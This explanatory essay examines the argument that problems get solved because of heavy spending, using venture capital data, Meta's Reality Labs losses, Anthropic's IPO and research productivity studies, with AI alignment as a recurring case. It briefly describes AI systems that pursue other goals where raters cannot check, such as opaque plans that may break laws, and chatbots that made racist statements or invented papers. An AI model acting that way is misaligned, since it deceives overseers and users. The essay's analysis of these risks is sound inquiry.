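# Inferring that a problem will be solved from how much money is spent on it

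## The argument from spending and its premises

The argument from spending is the inference that people will solve a technical problem because they are spending, or will soon spend, a lot of money on it. It comes up wherever a technology works well in some respects and badly in others. For example, when a chatbot invents facts or a promising drug fails in patients, someone replies that billions of dollars are going into that problem. A variant is that somebody will fix the problem because whoever does will become very rich. In debates about artificial intelligence, people often use the same reasoning to reach a broader conclusion, that companies will make AI systems safe because unsafe ones do not sell.

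The argument has some merit, because money pays for researchers, equipment and repeated attempts, and people have solved many hard problems that way. But companies and governments have also spent heavily for decades on problems that remain unsolved. The everyday version of the argument gives no way to tell these two kinds of problem apart, because it leaves out how the money is supposed to lead to a solution.

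The variant about getting rich leaves even more premises unstated. A large unclaimed reward shows that a solution would be valuable, but not that anyone is trying to find one. Every competent person may have looked at the problem and decided not to work on it. Inferring a solution from the reward requires assuming that the reward attracts spending, as well as everything the ordinary version assumes about spending.

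Logic textbooks describe the *argumentum ad crumenam*, or appeal to the purse, as the fallacy of believing a claim because the person making it is rich. The argument from spending sounds similar but is stronger. Being rich has no particular connection with being right about batteries, but spending a billion dollars on battery research is connected with their future, because the money pays for experiments and the spender stands to lose it. People still commit the fallacy when they are persuaded by the size of someone's fortune without asking what that person knows about the problem or has staked on it.

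### Two routes to one conclusion

Spending could support the conclusion in two ways. It might be a sign that success is likely, or it might be what brings success about. Five premises are involved, the first belonging to investment as a sign and the other four to investment as a cause:

1. **Sign.** Heavy spending on a problem shows that informed people expect success.
2. **Cause.** Money brings progress.
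3. **Direction.** The progress is on this problem and not on a nearby one.
4. **Threshold.** The progress reaches the level needed.
5. **Deadline.** It gets there in time.

On the first route, spending is evidence because it reflects what informed people expect. Someone who knows nothing about batteries can still notice that people who do are betting on them, much as a stranger to horse racing can read the odds. The bets would be evidence even if the laboratories they pay for accomplished nothing. Besides premise 1, the route requires that informed people's expectations be a decent guide to what happens.

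If investment is instead treated as a cause of the solution, the argument doesn't require anyone to expect success. A government might fund a research programme because of pressure from voters, with low hopes for it, and still get a solution.

Spending may be a reason to expect success because money helps solve the problem, or because it shows that investors expect success. People often combine these two arguments and think they have two reasons for confidence. Sometimes they do, but if investors expect success only because so much money is going in, their optimism adds nothing to the first argument, because it depends on it.

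### Why the causal route needs all four of its premises

The easiest way to see that premises 2 to 5 are all necessary is to take them away one at a time.

The argument assumes that spending can cause a problem to be solved. For centuries amateurs tried to construct, with ruler and compass, a square equal in area to a given circle, and in 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that this is impossible. An institute devoted to squaring the circle would have failed however much money and time it had. Few engineering problems are impossible in this strict sense, but some need an idea that extra staff may not supply.

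Spending can produce real progress without solving the problem if the progress is in the wrong direction, falls short of the required threshold, or comes after the deadline. A company that pays to stop its chatbot insulting customers gets a politer chatbot but may make no progress on faults that customers never see. A machine that fails ten times less often than its predecessor is a real improvement, but it is still unusable if the job requires it to fail a thousand times less often. A vaccine that arrives after an epidemic has passed is too late to stop it, even if the vaccine succeeds by every other measure.

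The causal route requires all four premises to hold, which can be rather unlikely even when each one is fairly likely. For illustration, if each premise has a 90 percent chance of holding given that the ones before it hold, the whole route has a chance of 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. At 80 percent each it is about 41 percent, and at 70 percent about 24 percent. The chances need to be conditional because the premises tend to hold or fail together. For example, a field that is advancing quickly is more likely both to reach the threshold and to reach it in time. Anyone who estimates the four chances separately and multiplies them as if the premises were independent will probably be too pessimistic.

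If a premise is false, somebody may still solve the problem cheaply, by luck or by borrowing ideas from another field. But the spending is no longer a reason to expect a solution.

### What counts as solving a problem

Premises 4 and 5 refer to a level of solution and a date, but people who make the everyday argument usually specify neither. This makes the argument hard to refute but not very informative, since nearly every well-funded problem is "being solved" in some sense. Four levels are enough for the cases that follow.

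| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | The result meets the standard required | Jet engines on passenger aircraft |
| Solved within limits | It meets the standard, but only under stated conditions | Driverless taxis in certain cities |
| Managed | Nobody has solved the problem, but continuing effort keeps it tolerable | Software flaws, which companies patch as people find them |
| Open | Nobody has solved the problem, and effort does not yet keep it tolerable | Making sure that an AI system does what people want when its work is too complex for them to check |

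A problem can count as solved even if failures still happen occasionally, as they do with jet engines. Managing a problem instead of solving it is often acceptable too, provided that the effort continues and no single failure is ruinous.

The standard for machines is usually reliability, meaning how rarely a system fails at its intended task in the conditions it actually meets. Those conditions matter because a car can be very reliable on a test track and much less so on a wet street full of cyclists.

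Alignment is different from performance. An AI system is aligned if it tries to do what its developers or users want, even where nobody can check. An aligned system may still be bad at its job, and a system that performs well on everything its developers measure may be pursuing something else where they can't check. In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023), Leopold Aschenbrenner explains why checking matters. Developers trained the chatbots of the time partly by having people rate the answers. If a much more capable model proposes a business plan, with computer code, that is too complicated for any human to follow, raters can't tell whether it breaks any laws, so their ratings can't train the model to avoid such plans.

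The same essay illustrates neglectedness, which is how little work a problem gets relative to its importance. Aschenbrenner estimated that in early 2023 about 300 researchers, "counting generously", worked full time on technical AI safety, against perhaps 100,000 in machine learning as a whole. At OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, about seven of some 400 staff were then on the team for aligning systems more capable than people. The direction premise matters here too, because a field can be rich while an important problem inside it is neglected, and total spending on the field is then very weak evidence about whether that problem will be solved.

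### People who argue this way

Few writers state the argument as bluntly as people do in conversation. The published versions are more qualified or are based on something besides money, and none of those below relies much on investment as a sign that a problem will be solved.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta and a winner of the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, gave one of the best-known arguments from precedent at a press event in Paris in June 2023. He said that asking now how anyone will make human-level AI safe is like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. Engineers did eventually make turbojets extremely safe. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) also quotes his fallback: "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it." *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers 'preposterous'*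 (Kahn, 2023) attributes the turbojet's safety to careful engineering and safety protocols, and money plays no part in the explanation. LeCun's comparison belongs here because others use it to support premises 2 and 4, arguing that industries that want a dangerous machine to work eventually make it work safely.

In the TIME interview *Yann LeCun*, LeCun said that airliners took decades of fine tuning, and called AI safety "a complicated engineering problem that we haven't even begun to solve". TIME's editors inserted a note that thousands of passengers had died in the trial and error behind today's aviation safety. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety* quotes him as expecting "a process of iterative refinement", in which slight errors may hurt some people, as cars and aeroplanes have, but will not wipe out humanity. Learning from accidents works when a technology's early accidents are small enough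 to learn from, and LeCun's critics doubt that this will be true of very capable AI. If they are right, AI safety has to be solved before the first serious accident, without the decades that aviation had.

LeCun took part in a public debate that summer on whether AI is a threat to humanity's survival. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Munk AI debate*, notes that LeCun suggested there was no such threat because people will solve the problem, while his opponents wanted people to admit the threat so that they would solve it. Byrnes compares this to fires in cities. An outside observer can correctly say that fires rarely spread through a whole city. The fire chief can't reason like that, because the observer is right only as long as the fire department treats fire as an extremely serious problem. Similarly, the argument from spending is much safer for a bystander to use than for someone deciding how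 much to spend.

In *If your AI model is going to sell, it has to be safe*, Haydn Belfield (2023), a researcher at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, appeals to the profit motive by contrasting companies that skimped on safety with one that did not. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because it was making racist statements, and in 2022, Meta withdrew Galactica after three days because it made up academic papers. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4. It reported that, in its internal tests, the model was 82 percent less likely than its predecessor to respond to requests for disallowed content and 40 percent more likely to give factual answers. Unlike Tay and Galactica, ChatGPT had stayed online and was earning money.

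This is good evidence that safety can be profitable. Belfield uses it to urge companies to invest in safety, a more modest aim than predicting that the market will solve the problem. He says that GPT-4 still made things up, that regulation would soon demand safety work anyway, and that many technical challenges remained unsolved. He also mentions that Microsoft had recently laid off its AI ethics and society team while promoting its new models, so the incentive evidently does not affect everyone. Users spotted all the failures in his examples within hours or days.

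Aschenbrenner went further in a companion essay to the one on neglected alignment. He argued that anyone who wants to win the race to AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) should invest heavily in alignment, because a company that can't align a system may be unable to deploy it. Part of the pressure would come from customers, but he also expected journalists, governments, employees and company boards to react as AI grew more powerful, roughly as societies reacted to covid in early 2020, late and clumsily but with great force. He thought alignment would be extremely valuable commercially even if it turned out to be a major barrier in only half of the possible futures.

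Aschenbrenner thought alignment was solvable, but he also thought that the field was not on track to solve it and that public pressure might prove ineffectual. He called for billion-dollar efforts on the scale of the moon landing because nobody was making them. Citing him as saying that the incentives will lead to a solution would misrepresent a call for spending as a prediction of success.

The purest example of the causal route comes from a 2025 discussion of the post *10-year timelines remain unlikely despite DeepSeek and o3* on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI and its risks. The post argued that language models had become good at generating thoughts but still lacked an equally good way of assessing them, and that developing one could take many years. Several readers couldn't see why it would take so long, and one pointed out that developers would have "literally billions in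 funding to make it happen". The post's author replied that a "snappy" estimate would be 61 years, the time from the founding of AI in 1956 to the invention of the transformer, the design underlying modern language models. The author agreed that this was not the right answer either.

Another commenter objected to counting in years at all. They argued that within a couple of years, investment in AI would match or exceed everything ever spent on the field. If someone identified a research bottleneck, companies would pay for huge numbers of researchers from any subject that might help, even philosophy or neurobiology. Companies could waste most of that money and it would not matter, the commenter said, because the prize was many times the size of the world economy.

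The commenter concedes that much of the new money will go into physical infrastructure, and applies the argument only to an identified bottleneck that is plausibly the main obstacle to AGI. Under that condition the premise about direction holds, because the companies cannot get the product they want without solving the problem. For the threshold and the deadline, the commenter relies on the amount of money alone. The remark about waste weakens this somewhat, because if most of the money does nothing, the total is a poor measure of how much useful work is being done. Because of the condition, the argument also gives no reason to expect a large effort on a fault that nobody has identified or that does not stand between a company and its product.

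Another LessWrong post considers whether alignment is that kind of fault, and divides "alignment by default" into three theses. The strongest is that ordinary training techniques are enough. The second, the "default market" thesis, is that even if those techniques fall short, companies competing to sell useful, reliable and harmless products will solve alignment as a by-product. The third adds conventional government measures such as liability law and safety standards. The post gives rough credences of 15 percent that ordinary techniques are enough, 30 percent that they are not but the market is, 20 percent that the market is not but conventional government measures are, and 35 percent that the world needs something more unusual.

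The four figures add up to 100, so they are most naturally read as shares of a single whole, although the wording makes the middle ones sound conditional. On that reading, the author gives a 45 percent chance that the market or something easier is sufficient, and a 55 percent chance that neither is. One reader wondered why customers would add so much to researchers' existing motive to avoid being killed by what they build. Another denied that markets reward harmlessness at all and credited regulation instead.

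*Different senses of alignment by default* describes a similar market view and gives it "low, but non-negligible, credence". It considers the view more plausible for near-term systems whose harms people can easily see than for dangers that are catastrophic, diffuse or delayed. It lists LeCun as probably holding this view, although in his turbojet example he credits engineers with making the jets safe and doesn't mention customers.

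A 2026 post, *Why AI safety should be for profit*, makes the bolder claim that the profit motive will do more for safety than altruism ever could. It argues from cybersecurity, where expensive breaches created a large industry, and expects lawsuits and regulation to make unsafe AI expensive too. The post also reports an objection from Kat Woods, who says that customers mostly want their own lives to improve immediately, and that "going fast in the wrong direction doesn't matter." David Krueger makes a related objection to the reassurance that companies will make AI safe. He writes that protection from existential risk is a common good, so economics predicts that companies will supply too little of it. Both objections are compatible with money bringing progress, but they contradict premise 3, that the progress will be on the problem in question.

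## What an investment says about the chance of success

A sensible investor considers how much success would be worth as well as how likely it is, and may back something that will probably fail if success would be valuable enough. So the first premise, that heavy spending on a problem shows that informed people expect success, does not always hold.

### The break-even rule

An investor who wants to make money on average will pay a cost C for a probability p of a payoff V whenever

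p × V > C, or equivalently p > C / V.

Suppose a company spends $10 billion trying to solve a problem, and a solution would earn it $200 billion. The investment breaks even if the chance of success is 10/200, or 5 percent. An outsider who knows both figures can infer that the company puts its chance above 5 percent, but not how far above. The company would spend the same $10 billion if it thought the chance was 90 percent.

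This minimum falls as the prize grows. If the solution were worth $1 trillion, spending the same $10 billion would make sense with a 1 percent chance of success. This weakens the argument that somebody will solve a problem because the solution would make them rich, since when the prize is big enough, people may invest without expecting to succeed.

Investors usually want better odds than this. If the payoff is ten years away and the investor could earn 10 percent a year elsewhere, $200 billion then is worth about $77 billion now, and the break-even chance rises to 13 percent. Investors who dislike risk want a higher chance still. But partial success often pays something, so an investor can accept a lower chance of a full solution.

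Venture capital, in which firms buy stakes in young companies, fits the rule well. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) examined American startups that got their first early-stage funding between 1985 and 2009. About 55 percent lost money for their investors. Only 6 percent returned more than five times the investment, but those accounted for about half of all the money returned. The venture firm Sequoia Capital put $12.5 million into Google in 1999 and had made 320 times its money by 2005. If an investor had known the size of that payoff beforehand, a 1 in 320 chance of getting it would have been enough to break even on average.

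Professional investors also struggle to predict which of their investments will do well. Partners at one successful venture firm scored each startup when they first invested in it, and the correlation between those scores and the eventual returns was 0.1, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The scores cover only startups that the firm chose to fund, so the partners may still have been good at rejecting hopeless ones. A startup can also fail because nobody wants its product, even if the technology works, so these figures are only a rough guide to whether a technical problem will be solved.

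### Ten companies and one obstacle

When many companies work on the same problem, the chance that at least one succeeds depends on how closely their chances are linked. Suppose ten companies each make the bet above, each with a 5 percent chance of success and its own $200 billion to win. If their chances are independent, the probability that all ten fail is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40 percent. But if all ten depend on overcoming the same obstacle, and would all succeed if it were overcome, the chance that at least one succeeds is still 5 percent.

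Most real cases are somewhere in between. Say there is a 10 percent chance that the obstacle can be overcome, and if it can, each company has an even chance of success. Each company's chance is still 5 percent, and the chance that at least one succeeds is just under 10 percent. In all three cases the companies have spent $100 billion between them and each has made a reasonable bet, so an outsider can't use the spending to tell the cases apart. It would be more useful to know whether the companies are trying different methods and whether they all depend on the same discovery.

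Investors' opinions can depend on each other. If nine investors put money in because a tenth did, an outsider has learned only the tenth investor's opinion. Kerr and colleagues mention that venture investors herd around certain popular sectors.

### Staged bets

Investors seldom provide all the money at once. Kerr and colleagues give the example of a project that costs $110 and has a 1 percent chance of being worth $10,000. The expected payoff is $100, so nobody should fund it outright. But suppose a test has a 10 percent chance of a good result, and that after a good result the project has a 10 percent chance of working. The overall chance is still 1 percent, but the investor can abandon the project after a bad result and would make $890 on average after a good one. It therefore makes sense to pay up to $89 for the test, which is 10 percent of $890.

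If the company in the $10 billion example spends $1 billion first, and the other $9 billion only after a good result that has a 10 percent chance, it expects to spend $1.9 billion in total. Its break-even chance is then slightly under 1 percent instead of 5 percent. Newspapers would probably still report a $10 billion investment.

Kerr and colleagues describe a similar case in biotechnology. A small company's first experiment raises a drug's estimated chance of becoming a blockbuster from 0.1 percent to 5 percent. A pharmaceutical company will pay for that 5 percent chance because it holds many such projects and expects most of them to fail.

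Cheap tests also affect which problems get money. *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) describes how investors began giving a little money to more startups and became more likely to abandon each one. Funding shifted towards innovations whose prospects investors could learn quickly and cheaply, and away from complex technologies where early experiments cost more and reveal less. So a lack of investment isn't strong evidence that a problem is insoluble, because possible solutions may just be expensive to test.

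Inferring progress from continued spending assumes that somebody stops paying when the results are bad. Venture firms are set up to do that, according to Kerr and colleagues, but large corporations often find it difficult, because managers' careers depend on the project and the parent company can keep it going for another year. Continued spending by a large company is therefore weaker evidence of progress than a new funding round from outside investors who have looked at the results.

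### Races, and the case of Reality Labs

A company may also invest because it fears what it would lose if a rival succeeded and it didn't. The break-even rule adds that loss to the prize. If success would bring in $200 billion and also save $200 billion of existing business from a rival, a $10 billion stake breaks even at a 2.5 percent chance of success.

Meta, the owner of Facebook, is a well-documented example because an email explaining its chief executive's reasons came out in a lawsuit. In *VR / AR strategy and One*, Zuckerberg (2015) predicted that virtual and augmented reality would be the next major computing platform in about ten years. He wrote that Facebook was vulnerable to Google and Apple because they made the major phone platforms, and he wanted a stronger position on whatever came next. He favoured buying Unity, which makes software for building games, partly because a hostile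 rival might buy it first. He thought avoiding that risk was probably worth the price on its own, and wrote that "a few billion dollars is expensive, but we can afford it." He admitted that "we cannot definitively say that if we do X, we will succeed", only that the investment would improve the chances.

Facebook never bought Unity, but it went on to spend far more than a few billion. In 2021 Zuckerberg declared that the company would be "metaverse-first, not Facebook-first" (Fortune, 2024). The metaverse is a network of shared virtual worlds. Reality Labs, the division that makes Meta's virtual and augmented reality products, had an operating loss of $17.7 billion in 2024 and $19.2 billion in 2025, on revenue of little more than $2 billion a year (Meta, 2026). By the middle of 2026 its losses since late 2020 totaled close to $88 billion, according to TechSpot's *Meta's Reality Labs division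 lost $4.6 billion in Q2 2026* (2026). Output Lag's *Meta Quest headset sales are down* (2026) reports a further loss of $4.13 billion for the third quarter, which brings the total to about $92 billion.

These are operating losses in a division that is still running, not a formal write-off. Meta plans to sell new virtual reality glasses in spring 2027, and the investment may yet pay off. But eleven years after the email, Reality Labs' quarterly revenue was $443 million and falling, and Meta had cut a tenth of the division's roughly 15,000 staff. Meta's headsets work but haven't become the next major platform, so in terms of the five premises, the progress has fallen short of the threshold and missed the deadline.

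Meta is rich enough to spend these sums without being very confident of success. Its apps made an operating profit of $102 billion in 2025, more than five times what Reality Labs lost. The email predates most of the spending, so it is better evidence of why Meta started than of why it continued. Still, the person who presumably knew most about the plan told his colleagues to expect better odds and a stronger position, but did not assure them that it would work. Several companies also spent billions on self-driving cars before abandoning them.

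### Bubbles

In a bubble, people buy an asset mainly because they expect to sell it for more. V in the rule is then the resale price, and the buyer does not need an opinion on the technology.

Kerr and colleagues report that startups which got their first venture funding in hot markets, when money was plentiful, had the highest failure rates, but those that succeeded were worth more when they were sold or went public. The investors were not necessarily foolish, because they can back more experimental ideas when a startup can count on finding its next round of money. Still, high spending can go together with a lower chance of success for the average project.

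Commentators were still arguing in late 2026 about whether AI was in a bubble. The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026) warned that the longer the surge in investment and its "associated financial engineering" continued, the more damage its end would probably do. Shareholders reacted inconsistently to spending. Fortune (2026) reported in May that shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, had risen more than 9 percent after results in which it raised its planned capital spending. In November, *Investor scrutiny of the AI spending boom is rising* (Subhani, 2026) reported that they had fallen 13 percent after Alphabet announced capital spending of $51.4 billion and negative free cash flow (more cash going out than coming in). Both sets of results contained other news, so spending was only part of the reason. Subhani still thought the big technology companies were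 unlikely to stop spending.

If the boom in share prices is a poor guide to whether AI will work, a crash would be a poor guide too. Share prices can collapse for other reasons, such as borrowing getting more expensive or one large company getting into trouble.

### What Anthropic's shareholders were betting on

Even when investors are confident, it matters what they are confident about. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sold shares to the public in November 2026 in the largest such offering in history. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that it offered 980 million shares at $83 each. They opened at $111.50, which valued the company at about $2 trillion, and closed at $97.17, or about $1.75 trillion. This fall of a quarter of a trillion dollars in one day was probably not a response to new information about Claude's safety.

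Anthropic had warned the buyers in its filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as quoted by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The section on risks was 69,800 words long, against 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the section contains little about the risks to everyone else. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, argues that Anthropic played down the danger, with only brief mentions of existential risk and a mostly prosaic treatment of alignment.

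Investors bought anyway, at a price above the range that Anthropic had first proposed, but this doesn't show that they had weighed the danger and found it small. If AI caused a catastrophe that destroyed the value of everything, Anthropic's shareholders would be no worse off than people who held cash, so even a buyer who took the warning seriously had little reason to pay less. Lesser harms to outsiders reduce the share price only to the extent that courts, regulators or customers make Anthropic pay for them. The price is some evidence that buyers expected Claude to be safe enough to sell, but almost none about whether anyone will solve alignment.

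Anthropic's spending commitments are also weaker evidence that it will succeed than they look. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*, reports that it had signed deals requiring it to spend $900 billion on computing in the coming years, $70 billion of it in the next twelve months. Mowshowitz puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion and the company's money on hand at $131 billion. Either way, Anthropic has promised several times what it has. If the bet failed badly, the firms expecting those payments would bear much of the loss, so the commitments overstate what Anthropic has at stake. Anthropic is also in a race with its rivals, and Mowshowitz reads the filing as claiming that it will lose to them unless it gets AI to improve itself.

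### When spending is good evidence

Spending is still some evidence that a problem will be solved. Its strength depends on how much more often investors fund problems that people go on to solve than problems that people don't. Suppose investors fund 90 percent of the problems that are later solved and 60 percent of those that aren't. Someone who gave a problem a 20 percent chance of being solved should then raise it to 27 percent on learning that investors have funded it. If investors funded only 10 percent of the problems that stay unsolved, the chance would rise to 69 percent.

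Investors research firms before they pay, which is one reason to think they can tell the difference. Kerr and colleagues estimate that only about 1,000 of the more than 500,000 firms started in the United States each year get venture capital, but that venture-backed firms made up about 40 percent of newly listed companies over three decades. They also compared venture-backed firms with similar firms that had no venture capital. More of the venture-backed firms had shut down by 2007 (75 percent against 66), but the survivors employed 3.6 times as many people as the whole group had at the start, while survivors in the other group employed only two thirds as many as their whole group had. Some of this is probably due to the money and not to the investors' judgement, but investors probably still pick firms with much better prospects than average, even though most of those firms fail. Their research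 is most useful where they can test the crucial point cheaply before paying and where they form their views independently of each other.

Spending by insiders is good evidence that a problem will be solved if they have seen unpublished results on it, are risking their own money, and would have little reason to spend if the results were bad. A public share offering is close to the opposite, because the people who know most are on the selling side. At Anthropic, existing shareholders sold only about 24 million of the 980 million shares and the company sold the rest, so insiders weren't rushing to get rid of their shares. But the $81 billion that the offering raised reflects the opinion of the buyers, who know less than the insiders.

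A rise in spending just after a technical milestone is better evidence that a problem will be solved than a high level of spending. Spending may be high because the prize is large, the company is rich or it fears its rivals. If those things stay the same and spending jumps after a result, the most likely explanation is that the result made people more hopeful. In the $110 example, an investor who pays for the whole project after a good test shows that the chance of success has risen from 1 percent to 10 percent, which is a large increase, though the project will still probably fail.

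But milestones often change the other things too. Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, calculates that American business spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data center buildings was more than double its trend from before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. It had reached 2.5 percent of national output, compared with an average of 1.3 percent from 2009 to 2024. ChatGPT showed people that language models were more capable than they had thought, but it also showed how large the market was and gave every rival a reason to worry. Klein is most struck by how fast spending has risen since the end of 2024, two years after ChatGPT came out, and that rise is hard to attribute to that one milestone. And since companies can use the same computers for almost any kind of AI work, the increase isn't evidence that they have become more hopeful about fixing any particular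 fault.

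## How much progress extra money buys

The second premise, that money brings progress, is hard to dispute in its weak form. A laboratory with more money can run more experiments and will probably learn something from them. But people who argue from spending want to conclude that a certain amount of money will be enough to solve the problem, or at least will make success likely. Whether that is true depends on how quickly returns fall as spending rises, and on how much people have already spent without success.

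### Problems of unknown difficulty

The cost of giving every child a laptop is fairly easy to estimate, but nobody knows even to within a factor of ten what it will cost to develop a fusion reactor that produces cheap electricity. In *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research*, Cotton-Barratt (2014) asks how much money society should put into problems like fusion. He uses a model from the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. The model assumes that each problem has a fixed but unknown cost, and that people solve the problem once their total spending reaches that cost.

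If nobody has any idea of the cost, a reasonable starting point is that it is equally likely to fall within any tenfold range between some lowest plausible figure a and some highest plausible figure b. Statisticians call this a log-uniform distribution. The chance that a total of x is enough is then

P(x) = ln(x / a) / ln(b / a), for x between a and b.

Suppose the cost of solving a problem is between $1 billion and $10 trillion, with a 25 percent chance of falling in each of the four tenfold steps in that range. Then $100 billion has a 50 percent chance of being enough. If people spend $100 billion and fail, the cost must be in one of the two remaining steps, which now have a 50 percent chance each. Raising the total tenfold, to $1 trillion, therefore gives a 50 percent chance of success. Doubling it to $200 billion gives a chance of ln 2 / ln 100, or about 15 percent.

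Each extra dollar is much less likely to solve the problem than it was at the beginning. Going from $1 billion to $2 billion had a 7.5 percent chance of solving it, but after $100 billion has been spent without success, another $1 billion has about a 0.2 percent chance.

This calculation assumes that money can solve the problem. Suppose there was originally a 30 percent chance that it can't, perhaps because the problem is impossible or needs an idea that nobody will have. The $100 billion already spent was certain to fail if money can't solve the problem, and had a 50 percent chance of failing if it can. So the chance that money can't solve the problem rises to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or about 46 percent. Doubling the total now has only an 8 percent chance of success, and even spending the full $10 trillion has only a 54 percent chance.

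The table shows what the next $100 billion would achieve after different amounts of failed spending, on the same assumptions.

| Already spent without success | Chance that money cannot solve the problem | Chance that the next $100 billion solves it |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 36% | 22% |
| $100 billion | 46% | 8% |
| $1 trillion | 63% | 1.5% |

Money already spent on a problem without solving it is evidence against a solution, even though future spending makes one more likely. People often confuse the two. Someone who says that an industry "has spent $100 billion on this problem" usually means to reassure, but if the problem is still there, the sum is mildly bad news. It is reassuring only if it suggests that the industry will keep spending, or if the money has produced some visible progress.

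The investment in AI that impressed the LessWrong commenter in the first section would soon match everything ever spent on the field. That would double the total once, which in this example gives a chance of between 8 and 15 percent of solving the problem. The same money would matter much more for a bottleneck that people had barely worked on, because it could multiply the total spent a hundredfold. This is one reason neglectedness matters so much to people choosing what to fund.

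Steady spending becomes less effective over time for the same reason. Assuming the problem can be solved, a budget of $25 billion a year after the failed $100 billion has an almost 5 percent chance of success in the first year but only a 1.6 percent chance in the tenth. To keep the chance at 5 percent a year, cumulative spending has to grow by a quarter every year, so the annual budget has to grow by a quarter too.

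### How far to trust the model

The obvious weakness is that someone has to make up the range, but the answer isn't very sensitive to it. If the highest plausible cost is $1 trillion instead of $10 trillion, doubling the $100 billion already spent without success has a 30 percent chance of solving the problem. If it is $1,000 trillion, the chance is 7.5 percent. A thousandfold difference in the highest plausible cost therefore changes the chance of success only fourfold. Cotton-Barratt similarly argues in a follow-up essay that the logarithm rarely changes the estimated value of research by more than a factor of ten or so. The important exceptions he notes are impossible problems, such as building a perpetual motion machine, and soluble problems that are clearly nowhere near a solution, such as sending people to other stars.

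People usually know more about a problem than the fact that it is still unsolved. Fusion researchers, for example, can be nearly certain that spending an extra $100 today won't solve the problem today. A working prototype that is slightly too expensive should make everyone more optimistic than the formula does. But partial successes can mislead. If a research question breaks up into ten smaller ones and one of them contains nearly all the difficulty, a team that has answered the other nine may have made very little progress.

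Cheaper computers or a better microscope may also reduce the cost of a solution from a trillion dollars to a million, even if the people who funded those tools had never heard of the problem. In 2026, AI systems solved some mathematics problems that generations of mathematicians had failed to solve. A long record of failure is therefore weaker evidence than the model implies, but these solutions came from spending on the new tool, not on the earlier attempts.

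A problem can also be well worth funding even if the funders will probably fail. Cotton-Barratt's rough estimate for fusion assumes current spending of $5 billion a year, a benefit of $1 trillion a year from a solution, and a 50 percent chance of success by the time cumulative spending reaches 100 times its current total. On these figures, an extra dollar of research brings an expected benefit of about $22. This is a strong argument for spending more on fusion, even though the estimate leaves a 50 percent chance that fusion would still be unsolved after that hundredfold increase.

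### From one problem to a whole field

Returns on spending are much smoother for a field containing many problems than for a single problem. Cotton-Barratt argues that each doubling of total spending on a field should bring roughly the same additional benefit if its problems vary in difficulty over several orders of magnitude and the harder ones aren't systematically more valuable. The easier problems get solved first, so each new batch costs more than the last.

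In one of his toy examples, researchers face 100 problems, each 5 percent harder than the one before, and divide their efforts equally among those still unsolved. They solve 16 problems after spending 200 units of resources, 58 after 1,000 and 81 after 2,000, so ten times the money solves about five times as many problems. This pattern doesn't hold if one discovery is worth far more than all the others, because the value of the research then depends almost entirely on when that discovery is made.

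This matters for the argument from spending because people often use a field's record as evidence about one problem within it. A funder of the whole field can count on a fairly steady supply of results, but someone waiting for problem number 97 may see 81 other problems solved while that one remains open.

### Falling research productivity

Real fields seem to have diminishing returns, at least on the best-known measure. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured research productivity by dividing the percentage rate at which something improves each year by the number of researchers working on it. Because firms report spending more reliably than headcounts, Bloom and colleagues estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the average pay of highly educated workers. A general rise in graduates' pay therefore doesn't count as extra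 research, but a boom that raised only researchers' salaries would.

The main example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. This growth rate, about 35 percent a year, stayed roughly constant from 1971 to 2014, while the effective number of researchers rose by a factor of 18. Each researcher therefore contributed about an eighteenth as much to the growth rate at the end of the period as at the beginning. The fall ranges from a factor of 8 to a factor of 26 across the paper's industry-wide measures, depending on whose research is counted.

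| What is improving | Period | Change in research productivity per year | Years for it to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| American economy as a whole | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 13 |
| Transistors on a chip | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 10 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | −4.4% to −7.3% | 9 to 16 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | −3.4% to +1.3% | 21, or no fall |
| Drugs with new active ingredients | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | 20 |

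The ranges for crops come from narrower and broader definitions of the relevant research. Bloom and colleagues also found that research productivity fell in more than 85 percent of the publicly traded companies they studied. In two of their series on cancer, research productivity rose considerably between 1975 and the mid-1980s before declining, so research in a young field may get easier for a while.

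Chip research kept working, even though the percentage improvement per researcher fell. Chips in 2014 had millions of times as many transistors as chips in 1971, while research increased only 18-fold. Bloom and colleagues estimate how fast the difficulty rises as a technology improves, and it rose more slowly for chips than for anything else they studied. On their estimates, each doubling of transistor numbers meant that about 15 percent more researchers were needed to keep up the pace. For the whole economy, each doubling of productivity requires about ten times as many researchers.

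That difference matters a great deal for the threshold premise. If a machine's failure rate is a thousand times too high, its makers need to halve it about ten times. If each halving takes 15 percent more research than the one before, the last will take about three and a half times as much as the first, which a rich industry can easily afford. If each takes twice as much as the one before, the last will take about 500 times as much. The total budget looks the same in either case, so the cost of the last few improvements is a more useful guide.

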